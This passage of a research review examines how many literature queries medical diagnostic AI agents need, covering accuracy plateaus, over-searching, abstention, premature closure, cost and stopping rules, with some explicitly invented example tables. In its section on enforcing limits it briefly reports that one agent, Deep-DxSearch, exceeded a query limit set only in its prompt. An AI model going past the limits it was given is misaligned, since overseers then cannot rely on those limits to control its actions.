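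This model assumes that each query has the same chance of success whatever happened before. Real queries resemble one another, because the same model writes them about the same patient. If the first query fails because the key paper uses a different name for the disease, a rewording that keeps the old name will probably fail too. Some cases are also harder to search for than others. Suppose half of the findable cases are easy, with a 55% chance per query, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. The average is still 30%, so the first query does just as well, but later ones do much worse:

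| Queries | Evidence found if every case has a 30% chance | Evidence found if half have 55% and half have 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 3 | 53% | 42% |
| 5 | 67% | 48% |
| 10 | 78% | 56% |
| 25 | 80% | 69% |

*Illustration only.*

When cases vary in difficulty, accuracy gains slow sooner but continue longer. Going from 10 queries to 25 adds 13 points, compared with two points in the simpler model. After three failed queries, about 90% of the findable cases still unsolved are hard ones.

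Recorded searches overlap heavily. In the medical question-answering system described in *Med-R²* (2025), the retrieved documents changed a lot in the second round and stabilized by about the fifth. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) followed six general-purpose agents through much longer searches and found that 78% to 94% of search steps added no new relevant document.

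The model underestimates the benefit of extra queries because one query can improve the next. In the cisplatin example, i-MedRAG could search for how the drug works only after its third query had returned the drug's name. Accuracy on such questions stays flat at first and then jumps. An agent may also answer correctly without searching, or misread the paper it finds, so measured accuracy usually starts higher than the model's curve for finding the evidence and rises less.

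### Exam questions

Xiong and colleagues varied the number of rounds and the number of queries per round in i-MedRAG, using GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy tended to rise with more rounds on MedQA, whose questions describe a patient. On MMLU-Med, whose questions are mostly simpler and often need only one search, accuracy levelled off or began to fall after one or two rounds.

On MedQA, accuracy rose faster and plateaued earlier with more queries per round. This is partly because more queries per round means more queries in total, since two rounds of three queries use six and two rounds of one use only two. The result doesn't show that queries sent together are as useful as queries sent one after another.

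A test on patient records suggests that queries are more useful when an agent can read earlier results before sending more. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) compared an agent that searched a hospital record in rounds with a version that had to send all its requests at once. Searching in rounds did better by 5.4 and 1.7 points in two comparisons on text-only tasks. In one case, the first round found a blood thinner the patient had taken and an outstanding order for a CT scan. The agent then requested the scan report, found a large bleed in the brain and correctly predicted which drug doctors would use to reverse the blood thinner. A literature agent should likewise get more from six queries if it can read the results between them.

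Newer systems show the same early plateau on MedQA. In *SEMA-RAG* (2026), which used DeepSeek-V3.1, most of the benefit came within two rounds, and accuracy peaked at two or three. *RAR²* (2025) reports that accuracy generally rose with more rounds on MedQA and Medbullets, another set of exam-style questions, but by at most about 2%.

*Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what each round of searching adds. Its system, MedVRAG, searches images of journal pages, so it keeps tables and figures that text extraction often garbles. The model can answer after any round and must answer after the third. Across four sets of questions, average accuracy was 76.1% with one round and 77.6% when the system could refine its query and search again. The average rose to 78.6% when it could also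 keep notes between rounds.

On MedQA, roughly a quarter of the answers were wrong after one round. The second round corrected about 7.6% of those errors, which raised accuracy by a little under two points, and the third corrected about 2.5%, which raised it by about half a point. Each round took 16 seconds. The results come from a single run, so the third round's gain could easily be noise.

### When the limit cuts the search short

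*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, November 2026) found much larger effects. Gumus asked four open models about the effects of treatments and used the conclusions of recent Cochrane reviews as reference answers. The agents searched PubMed and a similar database, Europe PMC, and could open abstracts. Their answers had to give the size of the effect, the certainty of the evidence and any known harms, and another language model scored them from 0 to 1. The limit was 40 messages. If a tool call and its result count as separate messages, this allows roughly 20 calls, including those that open abstracts.

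When the agents could find the Cochrane review itself, only 11 of 780 runs reached the limit, and mean scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.90. Gumus then hid all Cochrane reviews for 40 of the 65 questions and blocked anything published after the review's own search date, so the agents had to work mainly from the underlying studies. The same limit was too tight for this task, and 43 of 160 runs ended without an answer. Mean scores fell to between 0.32 and 0.57.

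Gumus reran three of the agents with 80 messages on the 24 questions where at least one agent had run out:

| Agent | Answers submitted, 40 messages | Answers submitted, 80 messages | Mean score, 40 messages | Mean score, 80 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| muse-glimmer | 11 | 24 | 0.275 | 0.569 |
| qwen3.8 | 15 | 20 | 0.379 | 0.451 |
| ornith-1.5 | 4 | 17 | 0.113 | 0.400 |

The higher limit raised scores because more runs ended with an answer, and a run without one scores close to zero. Among submitted answers, muse-glimmer's average score fell from about 0.60 to 0.57 and qwen3.8's from about 0.61 to 0.54, although the newly answered questions may have been harder. The third agent submitted too few answers at the lower limit to compare.

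The rerun probably exaggerates the effect of the limit. Gumus chose questions on which an agent had run out of messages, so some improvement was likely on any second attempt. Of the 42 runs that the first limit had cut off, 15 finished within 40 messages on the rerun, 20 finished but needed more than 40, and seven ran out again. The whole gain for qwen3.8 could be due to chance.

Even an agent that always answers can lose accuracy when a limit ends its search early. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) tested this outside medicine, with an agent that looks up linked facts in a database and must answer once its calls run out. With a limit of 10 calls, the agent ran out on 118 of the 258 questions in the largest set, and accuracy was 63.6%. With a limit of 30, it ran out on 11, and higher limits brought no measurable gain. When few searches were cut short,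 the agent averaged about 13 turns per question, so a limit near that average would have stopped many searches early.

### Evidence from general search agents

Most tests that impose a search limit use general-knowledge questions. McCleary and Ghawaly (2026), in *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*, tested six models with limits of one, two and three searches, and with no limit on searches. Each search returned five passages, and the model could see how many searches it had left. These are the averages of their results:

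| Question set | 1 search | 2 searches | 3 searches | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (mostly single facts) | 59.2% | 67.5% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| HotpotQA (facts from several documents) | 56.1% | 71.3% | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA (harder chains of facts) | 17.4% | 24.9% | 28.5% | 34.4% |

*Average accuracy of the six models.*

McCleary and Ghawaly conclude that gains level off after about three searches. That fits HotpotQA well, but on the other two datasets, removing the limit added another four to six points on average. The effect also varied by model. On HotpotQA, going from three searches to no limit raised OpenAI's o4-mini by six points and lowered the small model Qwen 3 14B by five. When Qwen first wrote a research plan, its score without a limit rose to 75.3%, above its 69.4% with three searches.

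On HotpotQA, replacing keyword search with a mix of keyword and embedding search, then re-ranking the results, also added 9.3 points on average, about half as much as going from one search to three.

Accuracy can jump when an agent is allowed a second search on questions that need two documents. In *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026), a trained search model scored 11.0% on HotpotQA with one search turn and 41.4% with two, then levelled off at 42.6% from four turns on. The one-turn score may be low partly because the model had learned to search repeatedly, so some runs ended before it answered.

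Liu and Zhu studied much longer searches using BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 deliberately obscure questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. The agents could take up to 128 turns, and their median number of searches ranged from 14 to 33. Liu and Zhu estimate that with a limit of 20 searches, each agent would keep 86.3% to 92.4% of the accuracy it reaches without that limit, and that with a limit of 40 it would keep 97.0% to 99.8%. The loss at 20 searches is substantial, since an agent that answers 70% of questions correctly would drop to between 60% and 65%.

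The estimate is also probably optimistic, because Liu and Zhu did not stop the agents at 20 searches. They looked back at complete runs and counted a correct answer as safe if the agent had found a decisive document within 20 searches or had never found one. But the questions have 2.9 such documents on average, and an agent may have needed a second one that it found later. On the other hand, an agent that knows it has only 20 searches might use them more carefully.

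*TAEC* (2026) draws the same distinction for a system that searches visual documents. Its curve also comes from recorded runs and shows how early a system reaches its final accuracy, not how it would behave under a limit. A standard agent was still gaining accuracy at 19 searches, while TAEC's own system never used more than eight on the same questions. Agents that search differently can therefore need very different limits, even on the same questions.

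*K-BROWSECOMP* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared two limits, using questions about Korean culture and public life that usually require combining information from several websites. On a sample of 100 questions, raising the limit from 10 calls to 20 changed the accuracy of Google's Gemma-4-31B from 29% to 28% and that of the Korean model K-EXAONE from 12% to 16%. These differences, of one and four questions, could each be due to chance. Switching to another search engine while keeping the limit at 10 lowered Gemma's accuracy by 12 points and raised K-EXAONE's by three.

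Many of the failures happened after the agent had already found relevant pages. For example, it settled on a candidate before checking every clue, or applied each clue to a different candidate. More calls do little to help an agent that loses track of what it has found. But Lee and colleagues caution that their data on search use don't rule out a benefit from a higher limit. *DeepDive* (2025) trained a model specifically for long searches and found that the model's accuracy on the original English-language BrowseComp kept rising as the limit on tool calls increased.

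### Why wrong answers often follow longer searches

Agents tend to search more when they end up wrong. On the Korean questions, GPT-5.5 made an average of 9.2 calls before a wrong answer and 7.1 before a right one. In Liu and Zhu's study, unsuccessful searches were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones. An agent normally stops when it believes it has the answer, so it searches longer on hard questions, which it is also more likely to get wrong. These figures therefore don't show that long searches cause mistakes or that a lower limit would prevent them.

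The correlation can be misleading. Allowing MedVRAG up to three rounds raised its overall accuracy, even though it answered 81.0% of questions correctly when it stopped after one round, 74.5% after two and 70.2% after all three. Chen and colleagues attribute the falling percentages to the difficulty of the questions that reached the later rounds. A higher call limit also improved the DeepDive model's accuracy, even though answers that took fewer calls were more often correct.

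The pattern also appears between sets of medical questions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPMED*, trained a medical model to search the web and open pages. The model averaged 2.8 turns on PubMedQA and answered 81.8% correctly. On the medical part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, it averaged 11.8 turns and answered 26.8% correctly.

Question difficulty doesn't fully explain why longer searches go with wrong answers, because the pattern persists when different agents attempt the same question. Where Liu and Zhu's agents disagreed, those with the right answer had made 14 fewer searches on average. But failing to find the evidence can cause both the wrong answer and the long search, since an agent that hasn't found it keeps looking. On 366 questions, some agents found a decisive document and others didn't. Those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of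 the time, compared with 2.2% for the others.

Wrong answers can also follow short searches. A.X-4.0, another Korean model, averaged 1.4 calls before a wrong answer and 2.4 before a right one, apparently because it often stopped at the first plausible result. To learn whether additional searching lowers accuracy, researchers have to test the same questions under different search limits.

### How far the results apply to diagnosis

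The useful number of queries depends on the question, the search tool and the model. Up to a point, an agent needs fewer queries when each one returns more text. The agent in *R²-Searcher* (2026) searched more often when each query returned one document instead of three. Training also changes the number. Wang and colleagues penalized their model during training for taking more turns than its other successful attempts at the same question. On MedXpertQA, a set of hard medical exam questions, the penalty cut the average from 14.7 turns to 9.4, and accuracy stayed about the same (35.5% without the penalty and 36.1% with it).

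Diagnosis differs from all of these tests. An exam question supplies the possible answers, whereas a diagnostic agent has to generate candidates and may check each one. Checking five candidates with two queries each takes 10 queries. For a very rare disease, the decisive paper may be a single case report, which makes the search more like an obscure BrowseComp question than an exam question.

But diagnostic agents depend less on finding a particular document, so searching adds less. On BrowseComp-Plus, agents almost never answered correctly without such a document, while o3 listed the correct diagnosis in 84% of the case conferences with no literature tool. As more queries are allowed, accuracy probably rises only slightly for most well-described cases and levels off within five to ten queries, but keeps rising for longer for rare diseases.

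If that is right, Dr. CaBot's limit of 25 is more than a typical case needs. The agent that Zhan and colleagues trained gets only three searches, each returning three passages. That is too few searches to look up five candidates separately, although a strong model may not need to. None of these studies tested one diagnostic agent on the same patients with different numbers of literature queries, such as 3, 10 and 25, which would show directly where accuracy levels off.

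## Can further searching make an answer less reliable?

Further searching can make an answer less reliable, especially when the question has no definite answer as asked. An agent that keeps searching will usually find something that looks like an answer, which makes it less likely to abstain (say that the information is insufficient). But agents also make mistakes by stopping too early, and some failures have little to do with the number of queries.

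### Questions that should not get an answer

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of which have no definite answer. Some of these are about things nobody knows yet, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out essential information, such as whether "What is the capital of Georgia?" refers to the country or the U.S. state. The researchers matched these with answerable questions of similar content and length.

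Each model answered with and without a search tool, which allowed up to 10 Wikipedia searches and returned three short passages per search. On the unanswerable questions, a response counted as correct if it stated that the answer was unknown, pointed out the mistake or asked for clarification.

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions: correct answer | 55.5% | 68.8% |
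| Unanswerable questions: correct abstention | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| – Answer unknown | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| – False premise | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| – Missing information | 27.7% | 22.0% |

*Averages of nine models.*

The paper reports these changes as a 24.0% gain in accuracy and a 12.8% loss in abstention, but both figures are relative. In percentage points, accuracy rose by 13.3 and abstention fell by 7.0.

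Most of the fall in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight averaged 52.7% without search and 50.2% with it, and one of them improved slightly. For most models, search lowered abstention by about 2.5 points and raised accuracy on answerable questions by almost 13 points. The low scores on questions with missing information are a bigger concern, because the models answered most of these even without searching.

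In one of the paper's examples, a search made a good response worse. When asked for the latest coordinates of the lost city of Atlantis, the model Kimi-K2 replied without searching that no verified location exists. After a single search, it treated a real proposal as an answer and gave the latitude and longitude of the Richat Structure, a rock formation in Mauritania, as the most promising site.

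Models that search can easily make the mistake of answering an unanswerable question, because people write far more about what they know or believe than about what nobody knows. Only 13% to 22% of the passages retrieved for unanswerable questions suggested a problem with the question. The models abstained at least 89% of the time when all the passages suggested a problem, but less than 20% of the time when none did. Part of this gap may arise because obviously flawed questions are both easier to recognize and more likely to bring up such passages. When Xie and colleagues added artificial documents explaining why the information was unavailable, abstention rose by only 3.6 percentage points.

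### More turns, and what they cost

The team also varied the limit for one model, OpenAI's o4-mini, from 0 to 19 search turns. Accuracy on answerable questions peaked at around seven turns, while correct abstention fell from 52.3% with no search to 46.3% with a limit of 19. The overall score below is the average of the two:

| Maximum search turns | Overall score | Tokens per correct response |
|---|---|---|
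| 0 | 57.4% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.9% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.9% | 4,661 |
| 7 | 60.7% | 6,510 |
| 11 | 60.8% | 7,666 |
| 19 | 60.1% | 9,120 |

From three turns to 19, the overall score changed by less than a point, which could easily be chance. The cost of each correct response nearly doubled. Xie and colleagues use the term over-searching for this pattern, in which costs keep rising after the results have stopped improving. They calculate the cost like this:

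```
cost of one question = tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches
tokens per correct response = total cost / number of correct responses
```

Suppose a model writes 300 tokens, reads 2,000 and searches twice for each of 100 questions. If a token read counts as a quarter of a token written, and a search counts as 500 written tokens, each question uses the equivalent of 300 + 500 + 1,000 = 1,800 tokens. If 60 responses are correct, including correct abstentions, the average is 3,000 tokens per correct response. Now suppose two more searches per question raise the total to 3,000 tokens per question and the number of correct responses to 62. The average rises to about 4,800 tokens per correct response, but the two additional correct responses take 60,000 tokens each.

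Whether that is too much depends on the task. The paper notes that longer searches may be justified in medical diagnosis if they make errors less likely. The measure also treats a dangerous wrong answer and an unnecessary "I don't know" as equally bad. The weight of 500 per search looks too low, because at the prices the paper quotes ($5 per 1,000 searches and $0.60 per million tokens written), one search costs as much as about 8,300 tokens.

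The main comparison also involved very little searching. Six of the models averaged 0.62 searches on questions they handled correctly, when 0.36 would have been enough. The comparison therefore provides evidence mostly about whether to search at all, and little about the difference between 10 queries and 25.

### When the missing fact is about the patient

Abstention matters in medicine because patient descriptions are often incomplete. Suppose a doctor asks an agent why a patient has high blood calcium but leaves out the parathyroid hormone level, which helps separate overactive parathyroid glands from most other causes. The agent can't find this patient's result in the literature, but it could make 25 queries, find detailed articles on sarcoidosis and write a well-referenced case for a diagnosis that one blood test would have made unlikely. A better response would list the main possibilities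 and ask for the hormone level.

*Over-Searching* offers only limited evidence on such cases, since just one of its source datasets, MediQ, is medical. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) provides a medical parallel, although it didn't involve searching. It tested four models on 1,500 questions about facts missing from a patient's record. When the models saw only the latest visit, they correctly said that the information was insufficient 88% to 99% of the time. When the same patient's earlier visits were included, all four models did so less often, and the range fell to 70% to 91%.

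Better queries can't supply missing context about the patient. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) found that getting this context from the patient was far more effective than improving the query. Instead of simply abstaining, the model in *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) can ask for one more piece of evidence or hand the case to a clinician, so the doctor knows whether another test might settle the question.

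The simplest remedy is to warn the model that a question might be unanswerable. When Xie and colleagues did this with six models, average abstention rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. Adding examples of good abstentions raised abstention to 63.4%, with accuracy at 69.6%. For general questions, the increase in abstention is worth the small loss of accuracy.

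Prompting models to abstain may work less well in medicine. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) tested models on clinical scoring systems with some of the patient's information removed. In some cases the remaining facts were still enough to determine the answer, for instance because a risk score would be above the threshold whatever the missing value was. Prompting the models to abstain helped when the facts were insufficient, but it also made them abstain when the facts were sufficient. The models became more cautious overall but no better at recognizing when they should abstain.

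Training can make the problem worse if every practice question has an answer and only an exact match earns a reward, because abstaining then earns no more than guessing wrong. *EchoSpec* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model's abstention rate on questions whose evidence had been deleted fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% after at most 100 steps of such training. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) proposes a training method that accepts "not enough information" as a final output.

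Another method, *SAAS* (2026), penalizes searches made after the model has enough evidence. Its rate of redundant searches was 6.3%, compared with 14.8% and 24.3% for two other training methods. Avoiding redundant searches saves money, but a model that stops promptly can still answer a question it should have declined.

### A wrong first guess

A search can also go wrong if the model's initial answer is wrong. Kim and colleagues' repaired retrieval system uses the model's draft answer as the query. For the child with ehrlichiosis, a bacterial infection spread by ticks, the draft favored parvovirus B19, a common childhood virus, and the search found no evidence for the correct diagnosis. Mistaking ehrlichiosis for a viral infection could delay treatment with antibiotics, which don't work against viruses.

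The system's design made it hard to recover from an incomplete draft. The program searched using only the draft, not the original question, partly to keep the query within the search tool's length limit. If the draft omitted one of the child's symptoms, the query did too. The filter that checked the results could only remove passages, so it couldn't restore the missing evidence.

Drafts improved the search on average. In 27 cases that experts examined, the repaired system raised the share of relevant passages among the first eight from 41.7% to 53.7%. But it found no relevant passage in six of the cases, compared with five for ordinary retrieval, though 27 cases are too few to rule out a modest reduction in such failures.

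An agent that searches several times has more chances to notice its mistake. However, the same model writes the later queries, and retrieving many abstracts about parvovirus may make that diagnosis look more likely. One safeguard would be to include at least one query that lists the patient's findings without naming a suspected disease.

The closest test of this idea comes from outside medicine. In *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, Li and Zhao (2026) gave an agent 540 descriptions of scientific papers and asked it to identify each paper. The agent identified 96 papers when told to use the full description as its query, and 133 when it wrote its own short keyword queries. But the keyword queries missed 49 of the 96, so using both kinds of query might find more papers than either alone. Some of those 49 misses probably reflect chance differences between runs, since the team ran each method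 only once.

### The right paper, shown but never opened

Li and Zhao also recorded what happened before each wrong answer. Their agent saw a list of search results and then had to choose which papers to open.

| Outcome | Full description as query | Keyword queries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 96 | 133 |
| Wrong; the right paper never appeared in the results | 333 | 64 |
| Wrong; the right paper appeared, but the agent never looked inside it | 67 | 277 |
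| Wrong, although the agent looked inside the right paper | 44 | 66 |

Keyword queries were much better at bringing up the right paper, but the agent usually ignored it. Even when the right paper first appeared among the top five results, the agent never looked inside it in 83 of 175 cases.

With keyword queries, the agent answered correctly in 125 of 191 cases in which it opened the right paper, but in only 8 of 285 in which it saw the paper listed but didn't open it. Reading probably accounts for only part of that difference, because an agent is more likely to open a paper it already suspects is the right one.

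Of the 277 searches in which the agent passed over the right paper and answered wrongly, 167 ended because it reached its limit on turns or text. In the other 110, it stopped by itself.

As a remedy, the team then required the agent to open at least one unread paper from the latest results, if there was one, before searching again or answering. The agent made 27.4% more calls to read papers but opened the right one for only 199 questions, up from 191. It again answered 133 questions correctly, gaining 60 it had previously missed and losing 60 it had previously answered correctly.

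When the agent tried to skip the required reading, the program opened the highest-ranked unread paper. These forced calls seldom found the right paper, doing so for only 22 questions. They also used up turns, and the number of searches that hit the turn limit rose from 36 to 66. The rule made the agent read more but did not help it choose what to read, which was what it needed to do better.

The exact numbers don't carry over to medicine, because the questions were about finding preprints and the team had made sure that the searchable collection included the right papers. Dr. CaBot also receives abstracts directly, so it can get a paper's main findings without opening it. But a model can overlook text it has already been given, as GPT-4o often did in the study by Kim and colleagues.

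### Stopping too soon

Three physicians reviewed 216 cases in which Deep-DxSearch, the agent that Zheng and colleagues trained, left the correct diagnosis out of its top five. They attributed about 31 of the 108 rare-disease failures and 24 of the 108 common-disease failures to premature closure.

More searching would not have fixed many of the other failures. In 40 of the common-disease cases, the physicians considered the recorded diagnosis debatable, so the agent's answer may have been reasonable. In about 19 of the rare-disease cases, the agent failed to distinguish between competing diagnoses.

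The figures for premature closure are also uncertain. The physicians were explaining answers they knew were wrong, and stopping early looks worse in hindsight. The review didn't cover successful cases, so it can't show how often stopping early does no harm. The agent's limit of six retrieval actions may also have cut some searches short.

One tested remedy is to reward the search as well as the answer. When Zheng and colleagues removed the reward for varied sequences of actions, accuracy fell by about four points. Removing the rewards for finding useful evidence lowered accuracy by another 6.6 points on common diseases and 10.9 on rare ones. Before training, the model used the same four-step sequence in 62.8% of common-disease cases. Training made its searches more varied, but the failures above come from the trained agent, so the rewards did not eliminate premature closure. Nguyen and colleagues'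 procedure requires a comparison with rarer diseases, but they didn't test that step separately.

Repetition in the search results can also make agents stop searching early. *EchoSpec* tested three general search agents on collections that contained several copies of the same claim. The agents reached the primary evidence in 53% to 72% of searches when there was one copy, but in only 20% to 31% when there were eight, because the copies filled the top results and the agents stopped. They weighed the evidence well when they saw the primary evidence, but otherwise accepted the repeated claim 70% to 85% of the time.

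Many medical reviews may cite the same small study, so an agent that stops after finding three articles that agree may have found only one piece of evidence.

### Telling the failures apart

Changing the query limit doesn't reliably fix any of these problems. A lower limit leaves less room to recover from a wrong guess, while a higher one does nothing for an agent that stops after three queries. A search log, which records every query, result and action, can help show what went wrong:

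| Failure | What to look for in the log | Likely effect of a lower limit | Likely effect of a higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering despite missing information | Queries about a fact that no paper could contain, followed by a definite answer | Slightly more abstention, but fewer correct answers to other questions | More chances to find something that looks like an answer |
| Wrong first guess | The same disease in every query from the start | Less chance to recover | Helps only if the agent changes direction |
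| Right paper ignored | A relevant paper in the results that the agent never opens or cites | Less time to read, if reading counts toward the limit | Helps if the agent ran out of turns, but not if it chose to stop |
| Premature closure | A search that ends well below the limit, with no query about a rival diagnosis | No effect, or an even earlier stop | No effect, because the agent already had queries left |

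## How should a query limit be chosen and enforced?

A team can choose a query limit by running the agent at several limits, including zero, on cases with known answers, and weighing the benefits of extra searches against their drawbacks. The program around the model should enforce the limit, since a model can exceed a limit that appears only in its prompt, as Deep-DxSearch did. The program also has to leave the agent a turn to write its answer, and should accept "not established" as an answer.

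### What 25 queries cost

As calculated earlier, 25 queries that each return five abstracts of 300 tokens add 37,500 tokens to the conversation, or 1,500 per query. The agent processes far more text than that, because the program normally resends the whole conversation each time it calls the model. After the first query the model reads 1,500 retrieved tokens, after the second 3,000, and after the last 37,500:

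```
total input = 1,500 × (1 + 2 + 3 + … + 25)
            = 1,500 × 325
            = 487,500 tokens
```

This total is 13 times the retrieved text in the final conversation, and it excludes the patient's case and the model's own notes. Sending a 1,500-token case description 26 times would add 39,000 tokens. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of queries, so a limit of 12 queries would reduce the retrieved text to 117,000 tokens, less than a quarter as much.

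Several measures reduce the bill. Many companies offer prompt caching, which means they charge less for text the model has recently processed. If repeated text cost a tenth of the normal price, 25 queries would cost as much as 82,500 full-price tokens. The program can also shorten old results. *Harness-Search* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a general search system that keeps only the five most recent steps in full. Doing the same in this example would cut the total to 172,500 tokens, plus the notes that replace older results. But the notes may omit a detail that matters later, and rewriting earlier text usually forfeits the caching discount. Sending the queries in five batches of five would cut the total to 112,500 tokens, but no query could use the results of another in its batch.

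Each search round also adds delay. At the 16 seconds per round that Chen and colleagues measured for MedVRAG, 25 rounds would take more than six minutes.

### Comparing limits on held-out cases

The test needs cases that played no part in building the agent, in roughly the mix it will meet in use. The procedure is then:

1. Run every case at limits such as 0, 3, 5, 10, 15 and 25, with the same model and instructions.
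2. At each limit, record the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, along with the cost, the delay and how often the limit ended the search.
3. Plot these against the limit, with rare diseases on a separate curve if there are enough of them.
4. Choose the limit with the best balance of benefit and cost, and check it on a second set of cases.

An agent that is allowed no searches should have the same chance to reconsider its answer as the agents that can search. Otherwise, the comparison would make searching look more useful than it is. In *From Conflict to Consensus* (2026), letting the small model Qwen3-8B refine its medical answers over several rounds without retrieval raised its average score by 3.3 points.

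Raising the limit is worthwhile if:

```
G × (rise in correct answers) − H × (rise in wrong answers)
    > extra computing cost + T × (extra seconds)
```

*G* is how much better a correct answer is than an abstention, *H* is how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention, and *T* is the value lost per second of waiting. The rises are written as fractions of cases, so two percentage points is 0.02.

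Here is an invented example. It assumes that the agent uses every query it is allowed, that input costs $2 per million tokens without caching, and that each query takes five seconds:

| Limit | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Computing cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 18.0% | 12.0% | $0.02 | 10 s |
| 3 | 74.0% | 16.0% | 10.0% | $0.04 | 25 s |
| 5 | 76.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% | $0.07 | 35 s |
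| 10 | 78.0% | 14.5% | 7.5% | $0.19 | 60 s |
| 15 | 78.5% | 15.0% | 6.5% | $0.38 | 85 s |
| 25 | 78.5% | 15.5% | 6.0% | $1.00 | 135 s |

*Invented figures, for illustration only.*

Let *G* be $20, *H* $40 and *T* one cent. Going from five queries to ten adds two percentage points of correct answers, worth $0.40, and removes half a point of wrong ones, worth $0.20. The total benefit of $0.60 exceeds the cost of $0.37, which is $0.12 for computing and $0.25 for waiting. Going from ten to 15 adds half a point of correct answers, worth $0.10, but also half a point of wrong ones, which costs $0.20. The benefit is -$0.10 even before computing and waiting are counted, so the limit should be ten, although a team comparing accuracy alone would choose 15.

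The values of *G* and *H* are judgments, so the team should check whether different values would change the limit. If the team valued a correct answer at $100 and ignored the harm of wrong answers, the limit would rise to 15.

Stopping at the first step that fails the test can also be a mistake, because accuracy on questions like the cisplatin one can stay flat for several queries and then jump. It is safer to test the whole range and compare each limit with all the lower ones.

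Real curves are also much noisier than this one. If two limits lead to different outcomes, one right and one wrong, in 8% of cases, then the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy would be about ±2.8 points with 400 cases. Narrowing it to ±1 point would take about 3,000 cases, and few hospitals will have that many with confirmed diagnoses. If a hospital can't tell from its data which of two limits is more accurate, the lower one is the sensible choice unless it often cuts searches short.

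### Stopping before the limit

A single limit treats easy and hard cases alike. Luo (2026), in *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, measured how many searches a perfect stopping rule could avoid when a model answered general-knowledge questions and could search Wikipedia up to four times. In 27.3% of its searches, the model could already have answered correctly with the information it had. The perfect rule would have removed a quarter of the searches without losing a correct answer. It could also have raised accuracy from 46.5% to 51.5%, because some later searches turned right answers into wrong ones. But the perfect rule depends on knowing the correct answers, and practical rules do much less well.

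One practical rule is to stop searching when the results stop changing. The biomedical agent in Goyal, Seibert and colleagues (2025), *Biomedical Evidence Retrieval with Agentic RAG and Dual Text Encoders*, stops when its search results converge or after a fixed number of rounds, though the paper doesn't test the rule separately. Repeated results are a good sign that one line of searching is exhausted, but little evidence that it was the right one to pursue.

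In DEEPMED, the medical search agent from Wang and colleagues, a second model records each answer the agent proposes. If the answer stays the same for more than a set number of turns, the program ends the search and returns that answer.

The best-tested version of this idea comes from outside medicine. *TASR* (Kieback, Amadasun and colleagues, 2026) has the model stop reading passages when it repeats its previous answer and the estimated chance that the answer is correct exceeds 25%. The estimate comes from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, adjusted using 100 practice questions. The average score was 57.4 with 3.1 passages per question, compared with 54.0 for always reading three and 60.5 for always reading five. The rule achieved about half the improvement of reading five passages instead of three, while adding only 0.1 passages per question.

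In one example, the model had to name a 1979 film of a Shakespeare play. It answered *Titus Andronicus* after reading one passage and *The Tempest*, the correct answer, after two. Its answer was the same after a third passage, so the rule ended the process. However, the program searched only once per question and gave the model the results one at a time. An agent that writes its own queries can keep its answer stable by searching only for evidence that supports it.

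#### Can the model judge when it has enough?

Asking the model to rate its confidence works badly. When Kieback and colleagues asked for a rating from 1 to 5, 96.5% of the ratings were 5.

Confidence is also least useful on the questions where a medical agent most needs it. She, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, tested whether a model's confidence could decide when to search at all, which is a simpler decision than when to stop. They gave Qwen2.5-32B 500 questions from each of three sets. The last column below is the chance that the model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss:

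| Question set | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | Reliability of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (licensing exam) | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.78 |
| MMLU-Pro (health and biology) | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.89 |
| MedXpertQA (specialist questions) | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.51 |

On the specialist questions, no confidence threshold did better than retrieving every time. This may be partly because guessing alone would score 10%, so many of the model's few right answers were probably lucky. But five much larger models, which answered 30.5% to 57.5% of these questions correctly, did little better, with reliability between 0.41 and 0.61. She et al. recommend retrieving by default when nobody has checked a model's confidence on the kind of question being asked.

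A separate judge can do somewhat better, especially if it has to name what is missing. Luo trained small models to read the retrieved text and decide whether it was sufficient. A judge that answered only yes or no cut the average number of searches from 2.6 to 1.4, but accuracy fell from 36.5% to 31.5%. A judge that also listed the missing information cut the average to 2.4, and accuracy fell to 35.5%. On 800 new questions, the final version removed 3.7% of searches and lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. Of its 69 early stops, 27 failed the study's safety test, which required that the model could already answer correctly.

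Luo had set the judge's threshold so that at least 90% of its decisions to stop would be right. That estimate was based on only 11 decisions, and on the new questions 62% of the decisions to stop were right. A hospital that tunes a stopping rule on a few dozen cases could be similarly misled.

Having an agent identify what evidence is missing is useful even if the agent is poor at deciding when to stop searching. In *SEMA-RAG*, when an agent finds the evidence insufficient, it identifies the missing condition or reasoning step, and the program uses its next queries to search for it.

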